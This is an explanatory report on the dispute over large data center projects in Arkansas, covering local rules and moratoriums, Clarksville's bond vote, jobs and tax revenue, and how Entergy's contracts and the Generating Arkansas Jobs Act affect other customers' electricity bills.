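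Little Rock's draft deliberately avoids that subject. It acknowledges that only the state's Public Service Commission can regulate utilities and says the city is not attempting to do so. The utility must state in its letter whether it has enough capacity and whether it has identified upgrades, but the draft gives the city no power to refuse a project on the grounds that other customers might pay for the upgrades.

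The ordinance replaces company pledges on water and noise with requirements the city can check. It does not do this for electricity bills, so residents still depend on the state commission's decisions and an Entergy Arkansas official's pledge that rates would not rise because of data centers. This was the promise some residents trusted least. At the June 2 meeting, George Wise, president of the local Sierra Club chapter, said of it, "What's a pledge? I don't believe it."

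### Certainty and fairness

Supporters of rules can point out that, with rules, everyone knows what to expect. Little Rock's draft lists "predictability for both applicants and the public" among its purposes. A developer can choose a site or design a cooling system to meet a published noise limit, and a neighbor can measure the noise and complain if it exceeds that limit. During a moratorium, neither knows what the eventual standards will be. Rules also stay in force, while a moratorium may expire before the government has finished writing rules, leaving no new limits in place.

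Timing is another reason to adopt rules without a pause, if officials can pass them quickly. Little Rock's rules took effect within weeks of the mayor's announcement. The argument is much weaker for Pulaski County, where the rules took four months and a pause could have been in effect in the meantime.

Rules may also be safer in court than a moratorium. Hill County, Texas, gave up its moratorium after a developer sued, and Stowers raised a similar fear in Pulaski County. But Platt reported that Stowers had opposed the efforts to regulate data centers as well as the moratorium, so his concern is not clear support for rules without a pause.

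The strength of his fairness argument depends on what the government had promised. A company that spends money under one set of rules has a reasonable complaint if a government changes them halfway through. It is entitled to rely on a final permit, but buying land or commissioning a study is a risk that developers take all the time. AVAIO falls somewhere between those cases. It had no permit, as Griffen pointed out, but it did have a power contract with Entergy, which is not a commitment from the county.

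### Rules that miss the current projects

Critics reply that people filled these meetings because of two projects, and that a rule or pause exempting those projects does not address their complaint. Teri Drennan, a resident who supported the Pulaski County moratorium, said the AVAIO exemption was disappointing.

The reply also counts against Griffen's own draft, because AVAIO's power contract could have qualified it for the draft's exemption, which also covered the disclosure requirements. If the final regulations kept that exemption, AVAIO, the county's largest known project, may never have to show who will pay for its electrical equipment.

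Little Rock's draft does not exempt Google, so the difficulty there is different. Director Lance Hines said in late May that he believed the planned center already met the proposed requirements. If he was right, the ordinance would not change what Google builds, though it would still bind the company to its plans after opening. That has some value to neighbors who expect a company to cut corners later, but it does not help residents who oppose the center altogether.

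A county could fairly exempt only the first phase of AVAIO's campus, which the power contract covers, and apply its new rules to the rest, much as Fayetteville requires a new decision when a data center expands. Neither Vrbin nor Lenora mentions any such limit on the exemption that the Pulaski justices approved in May.

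## The case for building: the announced projects and the towns that want them

Of the six large data center projects proposed in Arkansas by August 2026, only Google's in West Memphis and Serverfarm's in Clarksville were under construction. Officials in both towns wanted the projects, and Clarksville's voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds for theirs on December 1. Supporters mostly cite jobs and local tax revenue. Some of their claims rest on published figures, and others on company promises that don't yet include numbers.

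### The projects and where they stand

The table gives the latest reported stage of each project, though several of the reports date from the summer. The last row is a Clark County project that fell through.

| Project | Investment | Size and power | Latest reported stage | Local reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, West Memphis | $4 billion | Size not reported; a 600 MW solar project accompanies it | Under construction since 2025 | Mayor strongly in favor |
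| Serverfarm, Clarksville | $6.6 billion | First building 300,000 square feet and 108 MW | Frame of the first building finished in October | Council in favor, some organized opposition, bonds approved by voters |
| Google, Port of Little Rock | $1 billion | 300,000 square feet | Waiting for wetlands approvals, with no final decision to build as of June | Months of protest |
| AVAIO, near Wrightsville | $6 billion at first, up to $21 billion | 760 acres; 150 MW at first, up to 1,000 MW | Announced in January, not under construction in August | Months of protest; the regional chamber in favor |
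| Unnamed company, Conway | $1 billion | 300,000 square feet | City had received the company's interest by May | Opponents crowded into public meetings |
| Bentaus, Miller County | Not reported | More than 2,700 acres | Land obtained by August | Little public attention |
| Unnamed company, Clark County | At least $1 billion | 991 acres | Contract terminated | Development board in favor |

Platt gave most of these figures in May, and *More Arkansas communities putting data centers on hold* (Platt, 2026) added the Miller County land in August. Bentaus, a Dallas-based developer, did not answer Platt's questions about its plans.

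Before Google came forward in West Memphis, Arkansas Business cited a Memphis Business Journal report that the project, then known as Project Pyramid, would cost $10 billion. Google's announced figure is $4 billion. Google has also set up a $25 million fund there for energy efficiency and weatherization. The $1 billion announced for Little Rock may be only a start, since the city's 2025 agreement allows more data center buildings at the port if "right economic, business, and market conditions exist", as Arkansas Business reported.

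The Clarksville project's reported cost was $8 billion up to May and $6.6 billion from July. The $6.6 billion figure is the better one to use because it is more recent and comes from the company. The $8 billion figure belongs to an earlier plan, which Data Center Map's *Serverfarm Clarksville*, an industry directory entry, describes as six buildings of about 360,000 square feet each on 135 acres. The building now under construction has 300,000 square feet, according to Baxtel's *Serverfarm*, another directory page. If all six buildings shrank by that proportion and the cost fell with them, $8 billion would become about $6.7 billion, though the closeness to the newer figure may be a coincidence.

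AVAIO's timetable looks doubtful. OK Energy Today's *$6 billion data center for Little Rock* (2026) reported in January that construction could begin within months and that the company expected the center to be "complete and energized" in June 2027. By late August, construction had not begun. Serverfarm took about nine months to go from clearing trees to finishing one building's frame, so AVAIO would have to move much faster to open a $6 billion first phase on time. AVAIO did start work on a second $6 billion campus, in Brandon, Mississippi, in the fall of 2025.

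The data center project announced for Clark County fell through. In April the board of the county's economic development corporation voted unanimously to sell a 991-acre industrial site at Gum Springs for about $11.4 million. The unnamed buyer, acting through a company called DC Devco, planned a campus with at least $1 billion of investment and 150 permanent jobs, Phelps (2026) reported in *Data center eyes Clark County, set to buy mega site*. The corporation later formalized the end of the contract, according to *data centers*, a page of stories on the subject from the local news site The Arkadelphian.

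### How Clarksville came to build

Clarksville is a town of just under 10,000 people in the Arkansas River Valley, with a university and a Tyson Foods hatchery. It has lost two factories, Baldor Electric and HanesBrands. State Rep. Aaron Pilkington, a Republican who represents the town, called them "two big economic losses" and said the region was "teetering on the edge". Eddie King, a city council member, said young people were leaving because few local employers apart from Tyson and Red Wing offered jobs people could retire on. Arkansas Advocate's *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

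The groundwork began quietly in 2022. In 2024 the Clarksville City Council rezoned several parcels near Big Danger Road from residential and commercial to industrial use for a hyperscale data center campus. Citizen Portal's *Clarksville City Council approves rezoning for proposed hyperscale data center campus* (2024), an automated meeting summary, gives June 27 as the date of the vote but is itself dated almost three weeks earlier, so the exact day is uncertain. Karen Fawley, a resident, remembers first hearing about the project from a friend around that year, which is consistent with a 2024 vote.

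A Clarksville ordinance also adds "data center operations" to the purposes of the city's industrial zoning districts, next to manufacturing and warehousing. Its stated aims are to make data center development predictable and to protect public health and safety. Clarksville's approvals met little resistance, while Little Rock wrote its rules in response to protests.

Some opposition began before any visible construction. An online petition, *Stop the Mega Data Center in Clarksville, Arkansas*, dates from December 2, 2025, after the planning commission had approved the first phase. Its few hundred signers, who were not necessarily local residents, asked the city and Johnson County to pause the project until the public knew who would use the center, how much power and water it would need and who would pay.

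In January 2026 Fawley watched from her mother's hospital room as crews cleared the wooded hillside next door. "It was really a surprise," she told the Arkansas Advocate, although she had known for some time that a data center was planned. The council had been approving the project in public meetings, but her account suggests that protest came late because many people took notice only when the trees came down. By then, she felt that nothing could be done.

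Residents held their own town hall on July 13. About a hundred people came, and they had sent in more than 80 questions. Only two of the six council members, King and Christel Thompson, attended, and they couldn't answer many of the questions. Mayor David Rieder held a separate meeting at the same time. Earlier that evening the council had postponed a decision on bonds for the project, and a planned discussion of a "community benefits package" was no longer on its agenda.

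Debra Hobbs, who helped organize the town hall, was running as an independent against Pilkington for the state House. Pilkington had founded a group that promotes data center investment and had sponsored the state's 2023 sales tax exemption for data centers. Both had a political stake in the dispute, so the council members and residents are probably better guides to opinion in the town. Thompson criticized the city for failing to inform people but hoped the center would help the schools. Bryan Connerly, a resident, thought the town had heard "a lot of promises" and doubted that big corporations always keep them.

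### The December vote

On July 30, a little over two weeks after the town hall, the council unanimously approved two bond ordinances. One authorized up to $50 billion in bonds for Hatchbo LLC, and the other up to $5 billion for Serverfarm's SF ARK1 LLC (Swaim, 2026, *Clarksville City Council approves $55 billion in bonds for data center*, KNWA television).

Opponents then forced a public vote by gathering 425 signatures, about one for every 23 residents, for a referendum on each ordinance. A yes vote upheld the ordinance, and each measure needed a simple majority, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026), an article from the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters approved the full $55 billion on December 1, Platt reported.

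The result stands out nationally. McCauley counted 47 local and state ballot measures on data centers that voters had decided by November 13, and classed 46 as limiting development and one as favoring it. The other two measures due in December, in Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, would also impose limits. But Clarksville's voters, unlike those in most of the other places, were deciding whether to uphold financing their council had already approved.

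The vote is good evidence that the project had public support, since opponents chose to contest it at the ballot box and had four months to make their argument. It is weaker evidence that the town would have chosen a data center if asked in 2022. Serverfarm had already finished the frame of its first building when people voted, and McCauley noted that the measures did not decide whether the company would build. Someone who disliked the project could reasonably have voted yes, thinking it was coming anyway and the town might as well get the payments tied to the bonds.

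Voting down the bonds would have been a gamble. Without them, Serverfarm would presumably have owned its building outright and owed ordinary property tax on it, which could have brought in more money than the deal on the ballot. But most of Hatchbo's equipment was probably not in Clarksville yet, and the company could have installed it in another state if it faced a larger tax bill.

### How the bonds and the tax arrangement work

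Opponents and supporters can both be misled by the word "bond", because the city is not borrowing $55 billion in the ordinary sense. Arkansas cities have issued bonds of this kind under a law known as Act 9 of 1960. A typical deal goes like this:

1. The city council passes an ordinance that sets a ceiling on the bonds and authorizes a lease with the company.
2. The city issues bonds up to that ceiling. The buyer is often the company itself or an affiliate.
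3. The money pays for land, buildings or equipment, and the city becomes their legal owner.
4. The city leases the property to the company, and the rent covers the principal and interest on the bonds.
5. Because the city owns the property, the company does not owe ordinary property tax on it. The company makes a "payment in lieu of taxes" instead, in an amount that it and the city agree on. This is usually lower than the tax would have been.
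6. When the rent has paid off the bonds, the company usually takes ownership for a small sum, and ordinary taxation begins.

A legal notice in Arkansas Online for a trailer factory at the Port of Little Rock describes the ownership, lease and rent in this way. It also states that the bonds are not general obligations of the city, so bondholders have no claim on the city's general funds if the rent stops. An older example, City of Conway's *An Ordinance Authorizing the Issuance of Industrial Development Revenue Bonds*, adds a trust indenture, the contract that secures the bonds. Clarksville's ordinances have the same main parts, each authorizing bonds, a lease and an agreement on payments in lieu of taxes.

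Clarksville's taxpayers should therefore not have to repay the bonds if Serverfarm or Hatchbo fails, but they could lose tax revenue. In a hypothetical case where the ordinary tax on some equipment would be $10 million a year and the agreed payment is $4 million, a supporter would count $4 million in new revenue and a critic would count $6 million given away. Who is right depends on whether the company would have come without the discount, which an outsider can rarely establish. The terms of the payment agreement matter more to residents than the size of the bonds. For example, a payment set as a share of the normal tax grows as the company installs more equipment, unlike a flat annual sum.

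### Why the ceiling is $55 billion

The ceiling is more than eight times the $6.6 billion that Serverfarm says the project will cost. Hatchbo accounts for the entire gap, since Serverfarm's own ceiling of $5 billion is lower than its planned investment. McCauley describes that measure as paying for land, but 135 acres in Clarksville cannot cost billions, so it presumably covers buildings too.

Swaim reported that Serverfarm's $6.6 billion includes the major mechanical and electrical systems. The $50 billion is for data center equipment and improvements that Hatchbo will lease, which most likely means the computers. In an AI data center, the computers can cost far more than the building, and companies replace them every few years. A ceiling high enough for several generations of machines would keep later purchases under the same tax arrangement. Hatchbo would also avoid having to ask the council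 to raise the ceiling, which could lead to another referendum each time.

So $55 billion is a poor guide to what anyone will spend in Clarksville, and supporters shouldn't present it as investment the town has won. Critics can more accurately cite it as the amount of property that the city has agreed in advance could come under a negotiated payment instead of the normal tax. Clarksville's ceiling is about 300 times as high as the one proposed in Jonesboro, a much larger city, which scheduled a hearing in May on up to $180 million in bonds for food and other manufacturing, according to NoticeRegistry's *Public Hearing*.

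Little is public about Hatchbo. It registered in Arkansas in February and appears to be a customer of Solaris, a power equipment supplier that also serves Elon Musk's data centers near Memphis. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* looked into a possible link to Meta and found no confirmation. The December 2025 petitioners had asked who would use the data center. The bond ordinance names the tenant, but it is still unclear whose computers the data center will hold.

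### Jobs during construction and afterward

The job figures that companies and officials have published are small next to the sums invested.

| Project | Permanent jobs | Construction jobs | Investment per permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVAIO, near Wrightsville | More than 500 through 2031 | Thousands | About $12 million, for the first phase |
| Google, Port of Little Rock | About 50 | Not reported | $20 million |
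| Serverfarm, Clarksville | "Hundreds" | Not reported | Cannot be calculated |
| Clark County (terminated) | 150 | Not reported | At least $6.7 million |

The AVAIO figures come from Axios' *Arkansas lands $6B data center deal* (2026) and KTLO's *AVAIO Digital to build $6 billion data center near Little Rock* (2026). Neither article makes clear whether the 500 jobs depend on the later phases. If they do, the first phase would employ fewer than 500 people, and the investment per job would be higher.

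A data center creates few jobs for its cost because most of the money goes into equipment. A factory with the same budget would employ many more people, but neither Clarksville nor Wrightsville had an offer of a multibillion-dollar factory, so it is more realistic to compare data centers with whatever else might come. Russellville expects 120 jobs from its Texas Roadhouse, more than twice as many as Google's agreement promises at the port. The restaurant's jobs probably pay much less, and King similarly complained that Clarksville had plenty of restaurants and convenience stores but few jobs with a future.

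The state requires little in return for its sales tax exemption. Platt reported that a company must keep an annual payroll of at least $1 million for two years after the center is built, or $3 million if the center is large. That payroll can include health insurance and retirement plans. Fifty employees at $60,000 each would meet the higher requirement.

Construction is the larger source of jobs, but it is temporary, and some specialized crews may come from elsewhere. The work can still last for years if a developer builds in phases, as AVAIO plans to do. Serverfarm's earlier plan had six buildings. A town that counts on those wages needs the later phases to go ahead, but they can be conditional, as in Google's agreement in Little Rock.

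A few hundred jobs would make a visible difference in Clarksville if local people got them, while fifty would hardly register in Little Rock, the state's largest city. Thompson hoped the schools could help local people get the jobs, after visiting a data center in Oklahoma where property tax revenue had supported a building for science and engineering classes.

### Local tax revenue

Tax revenue is probably the better argument for building. A data center puts billions of dollars of property in one place and brings few new families, so a town gains revenue without many more pupils or, once the construction crews leave, much more traffic. Even a heavily discounted payment could be large relative to the budget of a town like Clarksville.

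It is hard to tell how large the benefit would be. In July Serverfarm's spokesperson, Kurt Widmann, promised "millions in tax revenue" and hundreds of permanent jobs, and said the company looked forward to sharing details with residents. "Millions" could be enough to replace the high school's roof or enough to transform the school district. The council could have made the supporters' case much stronger by publishing a schedule of expected payments alongside the ordinary tax bill before it approved the bonds.

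Little Rock has given up revenue too. Platt reported that Google's project there and the unnamed company's in Conway will receive local property tax breaks. Little Rock also agreed to reduce or eliminate franchise fees, which utilities pay to a city on their revenue. Because a data center is an enormous utility customer, those fees would have been one of the city's more dependable sources of revenue from the project. The discounts on taxes and fees, along with a total of only about 50 jobs, make the financial case for the Little Rock project weaker than its $1 billion price suggests.

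### Secrecy and the officials' reply

Opponents object that officials negotiated these discounts in secret. Arkansas Business reported that city officials and companies signed nondisclosure agreements for the projects in West Memphis, Little Rock and Conway, and that Michael Montfort was the go-between for all three. When the City of Little Rock authorized its agreement with Willowbend Capital in April 2025, the public did not know that Google was behind it.

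Opponents of the Lollie Road site in Conway are still asking which company is coming. Their petition, *Toads Don't Suck*, named for the city's Toad Suck Daze festival, asks the city to release the full terms of any electricity deal with the intermediary, Forgelight Ventures, and to show how they compare with what residents and small businesses pay. The shared intermediary, the identical size and price, and the similar wording of the agreement point to Google, but they don't prove it, since an intermediary can work for more than one client.

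Some of this secrecy has an ordinary business reason. A landowner who learns that Google is the buyer will ask for more money, and a city competing for a project may not want its rivals to see its offer. But that reason applies only before a deal is made. It can justify hiding a buyer's name while the company is choosing a site, but it does much less to justify hiding the tax terms when a council is about to vote on them. The Clark County contract made a sensible compromise by requiring the buyer to identify itself before the sale closed, but the board still had to approve the sale without being able to tell the public who was buying.

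Pilkington rejected the complaint that officials had not kept Clarksville residents informed. "I don't necessarily know what they wanted us to do", Pilkington said, unless people expected television advertisements about the project. That defense has some merit, because the rezoning and the later approvals went through public bodies. Fawley thought the city and the company shared the blame with residents, who had not followed what their local government was doing. In Little Rock, the regional chamber launched a website about the two Pulaski County projects in May 2026, and the heads of the local water and wastewater utilities attended the press conference.

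The reply is more convincing about the existence of the Clarksville project than about its terms. A resident who attended every council meeting could have known by 2024 that a data center was coming, but nobody at the July 2026 town hall could explain what the town would receive for it. In Little Rock, the chamber's website appeared more than a year after the city authorized its agreement with Willowbend.

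## Whether other customers pay for the electricity

Utilities in Arkansas say data centers will not raise other customers' electricity bills, but many opponents of the projects do not believe them. Much of the argument concerns Entergy Arkansas, the state's largest electric utility, which has contracts to supply Google in West Memphis and AVAIO in Pulaski County. Entergy's customer information page, *Generating Arkansas Jobs Act facts*, says customers "will not bear the long-term costs of serving data centers." That promise covers only long-term costs, and the same page acknowledges that households are already helping to finance a solar farm tied to Google's project. It is unclear whether Google will make up for that money and whether anyone outside the companies and the state government can check.

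A county moratorium has little effect on whether other customers pay for a data center's electricity. Entergy spreads the cost of its power plants over customers in 63 counties, so a household in a county that has paused data centers still helps pay for a plant that serves a data center elsewhere.

### Who supplies the power and who sets the price

Service areas don't follow county lines, and most counties have more than one supplier. The table gives the main one in each place.

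| Place | Main supplier | Who controls household prices |
|---|---|---|
| Little Rock and Pulaski County | Entergy Arkansas | Public Service Commission |
| Russellville | Entergy Arkansas | Public Service Commission |
| Union and Independence counties | Entergy Arkansas in the county seats, cooperatives in some rural areas | The commission for Entergy, the boards for cooperatives |
| Carroll and Madison counties | Mostly Carroll Electric Cooperative | The cooperative's board, with limited state review |
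| West Memphis | The city's utility for residents, Entergy for Google | The city for residents, the commission for Google's contract |
| Clarksville and Conway | City-owned utilities | The city or its utility board |
| Miller County | Southwestern Electric Power Company, around Texarkana | Public Service Commission |

Entergy Arkansas is an investor-owned utility that says it has about 735,000 customers. The Public Service Commission must approve its prices, new plants and contracts with very large customers.

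Cooperatives belong to their customers, who elect the boards that set prices. Under the Arkansas General Assembly's *Generating Arkansas Jobs Act of 2025* (2025), a local cooperative can change its prices without a full commission case unless the increase exceeds 10% of its revenue, its board requests a case, or 10% of its members petition and the commission then finds substantial evidence that the prices are unreasonable. The act lowered the petition threshold from 15%, which helps members who object. But it repealed a limit of 8% over two years on increases that wholesale cooperatives make through a simplified procedure, leaving a limit of 5% a year.

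The commission does not set the prices of city-owned utilities. In Clarksville and Conway, the local government that recruits a data center therefore also helps decide how the utility divides the costs among customers. Residents can vote local officials out, but they have no independent regulator to appeal to.

West Memphis is an unusual case. Power Magazine notes that the city's own utility serves the town, while Google buys its power from Entergy under a special contract. Nearby residents who buy from the city do not pay Entergy's charges for new plants and would not see savings on an Entergy bill.

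### How much power the projects need

The 150 MW first phase of AVAIO's campus would use about 1.05 million megawatt-hours a year if it ran at 80% of its maximum (150 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8). Entergy and the commission compare bills using a household that consumes 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, or 12 megawatt-hours a year. The first phase would use as much electricity as about 88,000 of these households.

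| Project | Power | Yearly use at 80% | Equivalent households |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVAIO, first phase | 150 MW | 1.05 million MWh | 88,000 |
| Google, West Memphis, by October 2029 | 600 MW | 4.2 million MWh | 350,000 |
| AVAIO, if fully built | 1,000 MW | 7.0 million MWh | 584,000 |

These figures come to fewer homes per megawatt than the roughly 1,000 that builders often quote, because the assumed household uses more power and the data center runs below full capacity. They are still very large for a utility with 735,000 customers in total. Entergy may also reach at least one more agreement, as it reported progress on an Arkansas data center deal in November, according to Martucci (2026) in *Entergy sees progress on Arkansas data center deal, strong Q3 sales*.

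Arkansas Cypress Solar, a solar farm planned to accompany Google's data center, would have 600 MW of panels and 350 MW of batteries on about 3,000 acres in Jefferson County. The panels would match the data center's 600 MW demand only at full output, and they produce less under cloud and nothing at night. If they averaged 25% of their maximum over a year, a typical assumption for large solar farms, they would generate about 1.3 million megawatt-hours, less than a third of what the data center would use. The batteries could move some of that power to the evening, but Entergy's other plants would have to supply the rest of the data center's electricity.

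Google has also agreed to cut its electricity use at peak hours, according to a fact sheet from Entergy (2026). That could help other customers substantially, because a utility has to build enough plants to meet demand in its busiest hours. The fact sheet does not give the size of the cut in megawatts or the number of hours it would cover.

### Why a large customer could lower bills or raise them

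Entergy argues that a big new customer spreads the fixed costs of the grid over more sales. The argument is sound but has limits, as a hypothetical example shows.

A data center lowers other customers' bills only if it pays more than it adds to the utility's costs. For example, if a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 million megawatt-hours, it needs $50 per megawatt-hour to cover them. A data center that buys another 4 million megawatt-hours a year at the same rate pays $200 million toward fixed costs. Other customers' share then falls to $45 per megawatt-hour if serving the data center adds $100 million a year in fixed costs, but rises to $55 if it adds $300 million.

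New power plants and lines usually cost more than old ones that customers have partly paid off, so a new data center that pays the average price may not cover the cost of serving it. Whether other customers pay the difference therefore depends more on the data center's contract than on its size.

### How regulators approve a contract, and what it should contain

A company that needs hundreds of megawatts usually negotiates its own price with the utility. The utility then asks the commission to approve the agreement, known as a special rate contract. E&E News' *Arkansas solar project would power Google data center* reported that Entergy asked separately for approval of Google's contract and for permission to build the solar farm. Entergy says the commission, its staff and the state attorney general reviewed the complete contract before the commission approved it, but the companies have kept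 the main commercial terms confidential.

The main risk for other customers is that the utility builds expensive equipment for a company that leaves, scales back or never arrives. A contract can reduce that risk in several ways.

| Term | What it protects against | Google's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum bill | The data center uses less power than planned | $83 million a year, according to Entergy |
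| Contract length | The company leaves before paying off the equipment | 20 years |
| Exit fee | The company ends the contract early | Termination penalties of an undisclosed amount |
| Collateral | The company cannot pay when it owes money | "Guarantees", with no details published |
| Payment for new lines | Other customers pay for the connection | $190 million for transmission upgrades |

Entergy's list of protections covers most of what Synapse Energy Economics, an independent consultant, proposed in a study of data centers and household bills in Mississippi, where Entergy has a sister company. The study, *In the Dark*, recommended a standard minimum contract length, set formulas for minimum bills and exit fees, collateral, and public reporting. Synapse also had "serious concerns" about the assumptions behind Entergy's savings projections in Mississippi.

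Google's contract appears to fall short mainly on public reporting. Customers cannot tell whether a termination penalty would cover everything left to pay on the solar farm or only a year or two of it. The 20-year term may also be shorter than a plant's life, so customers could have to pay for the plant's last years if Google did not renew. They would also get a working plant, which might be cheap to run by then.

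### The Generating Arkansas Jobs Act

Traditionally, customers start paying for a power plant when it begins to run. Until then, the utility has to pay interest to lenders and provide a return to shareholders, and it adds these carrying costs to the price of the plant. Act 373 of 2025, the Generating Arkansas Jobs Act, lets a utility collect these costs during construction instead, through a separate charge on customers' bills called a rider. Entergy Arkansas' rider took effect on December 2, 2025, according to its *Generating Arkansas Jobs Act Rider (GAJA)* (2025).

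For example, a utility might spend $250 million on a plant at the start of each of four years, at a carrying cost of 8% a year.

| | Customers pay during construction | Customers pay nothing until the plant runs |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $20 million | $0 |
| Year 2 | $40 million | $0 |
| Year 3 | $60 million | $0 |
| Year 4 | $80 million | $0 |
| Total before the plant runs | $200 million | $0 |
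| Cost that enters rates | $1 billion | About $1.217 billion |

The second figure is higher than $1.2 billion because the utility also has to finance the carrying costs it has not yet collected.

Rep. Les Eaves, a Republican sponsor, told the House that early payment would lower costs over the long term, according to KTLO's *Arkansas lawmakers approve legislation aimed at mitigating energy bill spikes* (2025). He is right in nominal dollars. If customers then paid off the hypothetical plant in equal parts over 30 years, with 8% on the unpaid balance, they would pay about $2.44 billion in total by starting early and $2.73 billion by waiting.

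Customers get that saving by paying sooner, though. At 8% interest, the four early payments would grow to about $217 million by the time the plant opens, the same amount by which they reduce the plant's cost. A household therefore comes out ahead if its own interest rate is below 8%, such as 4% in a savings account, and loses if its rate is higher, such as 20% on a credit card balance.

Early payment also shifts costs from later customers to earlier ones. A household that moves away in year four has helped finance a plant it never uses, and a data center that opens in year five buys power from the plant after other customers have covered the carrying costs. Under the traditional method, the data center would pay its share of the extra $217 million. This shift is the act's most important effect for this dispute, and a contract has to correct for it to keep other customers from losing money.

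The act contains several protections:

- The commission must order refunds of costs that it finds the utility incurred imprudently.
- The utility must normally remove an abandoned plant from the rider, although the commission can let it keep collecting if the spending was reasonable and recovery is in the public interest.
- Increases in the rider may not push a utility's overall rates above a level 10% below the national average, unless the commission finds that higher rates would still attract economic development and serve the public interest.

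Entergy says its rates are about 22% below the national average. If that average didn't change, Entergy could raise its rates by about 15% before reaching the rate limit.

The commission also has little time to review filings. It must normally rule within 90 days on a new rider and within 60 days on an annual update. If it misses the deadline, the filing takes effect while the review continues. The commission still approves each plant and can order refunds, so John Pickett, a former chair of the commission, overstated the bill's effect when he called it "a full-blown effort to undo and destabilize rate regulation", in comments reported by Arkansas Business. But refunds protect customers less than rejecting a charge before it takes effect.

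### What households pay now

Entergy's rider covers two gas plants and Cypress Solar. Ironwood, a 446 MW plant in Hot Spring County, will replace an older unit that closes in 2027. Jefferson Power Station, a 754 MW plant, will be built on the site of the White Bluff coal plant.

For a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, the 2026 charge is $5.77, of which Entergy attributes $1.76 to Cypress. Entergy also proposed a $1.55 credit from federal tax benefits for its nuclear plants, which would reduce the net increase to $4.22. The credit is unrelated to data centers, so $5.77 is the better measure of what the new plants cost.

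The charge will probably grow as construction continues. The Arkansas Public Service Commission's *Annual Generating Arkansas Jobs Act Report 2026* (2026) gives Entergy's estimates for the same household, which rise from $5.74 a month in the first year to $18.59 in the fourth, about 13% of the starting bill. The part for Cypress rises from $1.76 to $7.62. If these estimates leave out Google's payments, the net cost of Cypress will be lower.

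How much data centers are to blame depends on the plant. According to the commission's report, a large "economic development customer" required Cypress before it would locate in Entergy's territory, so without Google there would probably be no Cypress, at least not yet. Arkansas Advanced Energy's *Statement on Entergy Arkansas's $1.6B Double Dip*, from a trade group for clean energy businesses, points out, as a criticism, that Entergy is retiring about 2,325 MW at White Bluff and Lake Catherine while two new gas plants, Ironwood and Jefferson, add only about 1,200 MW. But that gap supports Entergy's claim that it needed new gas plants anyway. It also leaves less spare power for a new 600 MW customer.

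The increases are much larger for farms. Farmers told the legislature's Joint Committee on Energy in October that the rider was adding thousands of dollars a month to their bills (Walsh, 2026, *Hickey apologizes for vote on utility law*). State Sen. Jimmy Hickey Jr. of Texarkana apologized at that meeting for voting for the act.

### The West Memphis agreement goes to court

Until the end of August, the public knew almost nothing about what Google would pay. On June 2 a reporter for the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette asked the commission for the contract. The commission released some records and withheld others as trade secrets. The newspaper sued on June 18, but a judge ruled that the commission had to consider the matter (Roush, 2026, *Little Rock daily wants contract for data center*).

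Jessica Kivell, a nurse in central Arkansas, was more successful with her own public records request to the commission, which sent her documents that Entergy says were released by mistake. She gave them to the Democrat-Gazette, which published its story on August 31.

The documents concerned Entergy's agreements with Altitude Capital LLC, a Google subsidiary set up for the West Memphis project. Axios' *Google will pay $716M for data center power* (2026) summarized what the newspaper had found:

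- Google would make $443 million in "accelerated payments" and $83 million in minimum demand payments, a total of $526 million.
- It would pay another $190 million for transmission upgrades.
- Service would begin in February 2027 and grow to 600 MW by October 2029.

The story said the $526 million would cover about a third of the $1.6 billion cost of Cypress Solar.

Entergy sued in federal court the next day. It asked the court to bar the Democrat-Gazette and the Arkansas Times from publishing details of the agreements and to order the removal of what was already online. It also sued Kivell and a Democrat-Gazette reporter, according to *An Arkansas Mom Obtained Public Records About a New Data Center* (Stern, 2026). The Times said it had never had the documents.

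U.S. District Judge Lee Rudofsky held a hearing that afternoon, much of it behind closed doors. Entergy argued that the usual rule against blocking publication in advance was weaker in this case because trade secrets are property. Rudofsky told Entergy's lawyers, "I think you have a strong case here", but said the First Amendment gave him "significant pause" (Platt and DeMillo, 2026, *Judge weighing whether to block Arkansas news outlets*).

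On September 2 he refused to issue the order. He accepted that some of the published information could include trade secrets but ruled that this did not outweigh freedom of the press, according to Axios' *Entergy loses bid to block Google deal reporting* (2026). Entergy then told the court that it would not seek a longer-lasting order, DeMillo reported. About two weeks later it dropped the suit (DeMillo, *Entergy Arkansas drops lawsuit over newspaper’s publication of data center agreement details*, 2026).

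Stern, who works for the Freedom of the Press Foundation and had urged the judge to rule this way, called the lawsuit frivolous. The judge's remark about a strong case suggests he took it more seriously than Stern did. He ruled only on whether a court should block publication at that stage, not on whether the documents were trade secrets or whether Google is paying its share.

### Whether Google's payments cover the solar farm

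Entergy said the newspaper had made a "serious and careless mathematical error" by counting one year of minimum payments instead of 20. In its own statement, Entergy Arkansas added $443 million to 20 years of payments at $83 million a year and got about $2.1 billion, more than the solar farm costs. Lee Wolverton, the newspaper's executive editor, replied that the $526 million figure came from the documents and that the records did not support Entergy's calculation.

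Google's spokesperson described all $526 million as upfront payments and said the company would also pay monthly rates for 20 years, but Entergy treats $83 million of it as an annual minimum. Google would keep paying after the first year under either account, so "a third of the cost" understates its contribution.

Entergy's total also has a problem, because the $2.1 billion comparison leaves out interest. In a letter to customers, Entergy Arkansas chief executive Laura Landreaux compared the deal to a car loan, with a down payment followed by years of installments, but a car loan also charges interest.

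Suppose Google paid $443 million at the start and the remaining $1.157 billion of the solar farm's cost carried 8% interest. Paying that off over 20 years would take about $118 million a year, $35 million more than the $83 million minimum. The minimum would be enough only if the interest rate were about 3.7% or less.

This does not show that Google is underpaying, because the $83 million is a minimum. At full demand it would come to only about two cents per kilowatt-hour, so Google's actual bills should be far higher. Tax credits could also reduce the solar farm's cost. But Google's bills must also cover its share of other plants, lines and fuel, and outsiders cannot calculate how much is left for Cypress without the rate, which Entergy had still not published when the judge ruled.

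The more serious challenge came in October, when regulators said Entergy's handling of Google's payments would cost other customers about $300 million, Walsh reported. Such a cost could arise from how a payment is classified under the act. The utility subtracts a customer's "contribution in aid of construction" from the plant's cost before charging anyone else, but it may credit other kinds of payment gradually over the life of the plant. Meanwhile, other customers could keep paying a return on the full cost. At 8%, the return on $443 million is about $35 million in the first year. The act does require gradual credits to provide "comparable benefits" to other customers, so the outcome of the dispute may depend on what counts as comparable.

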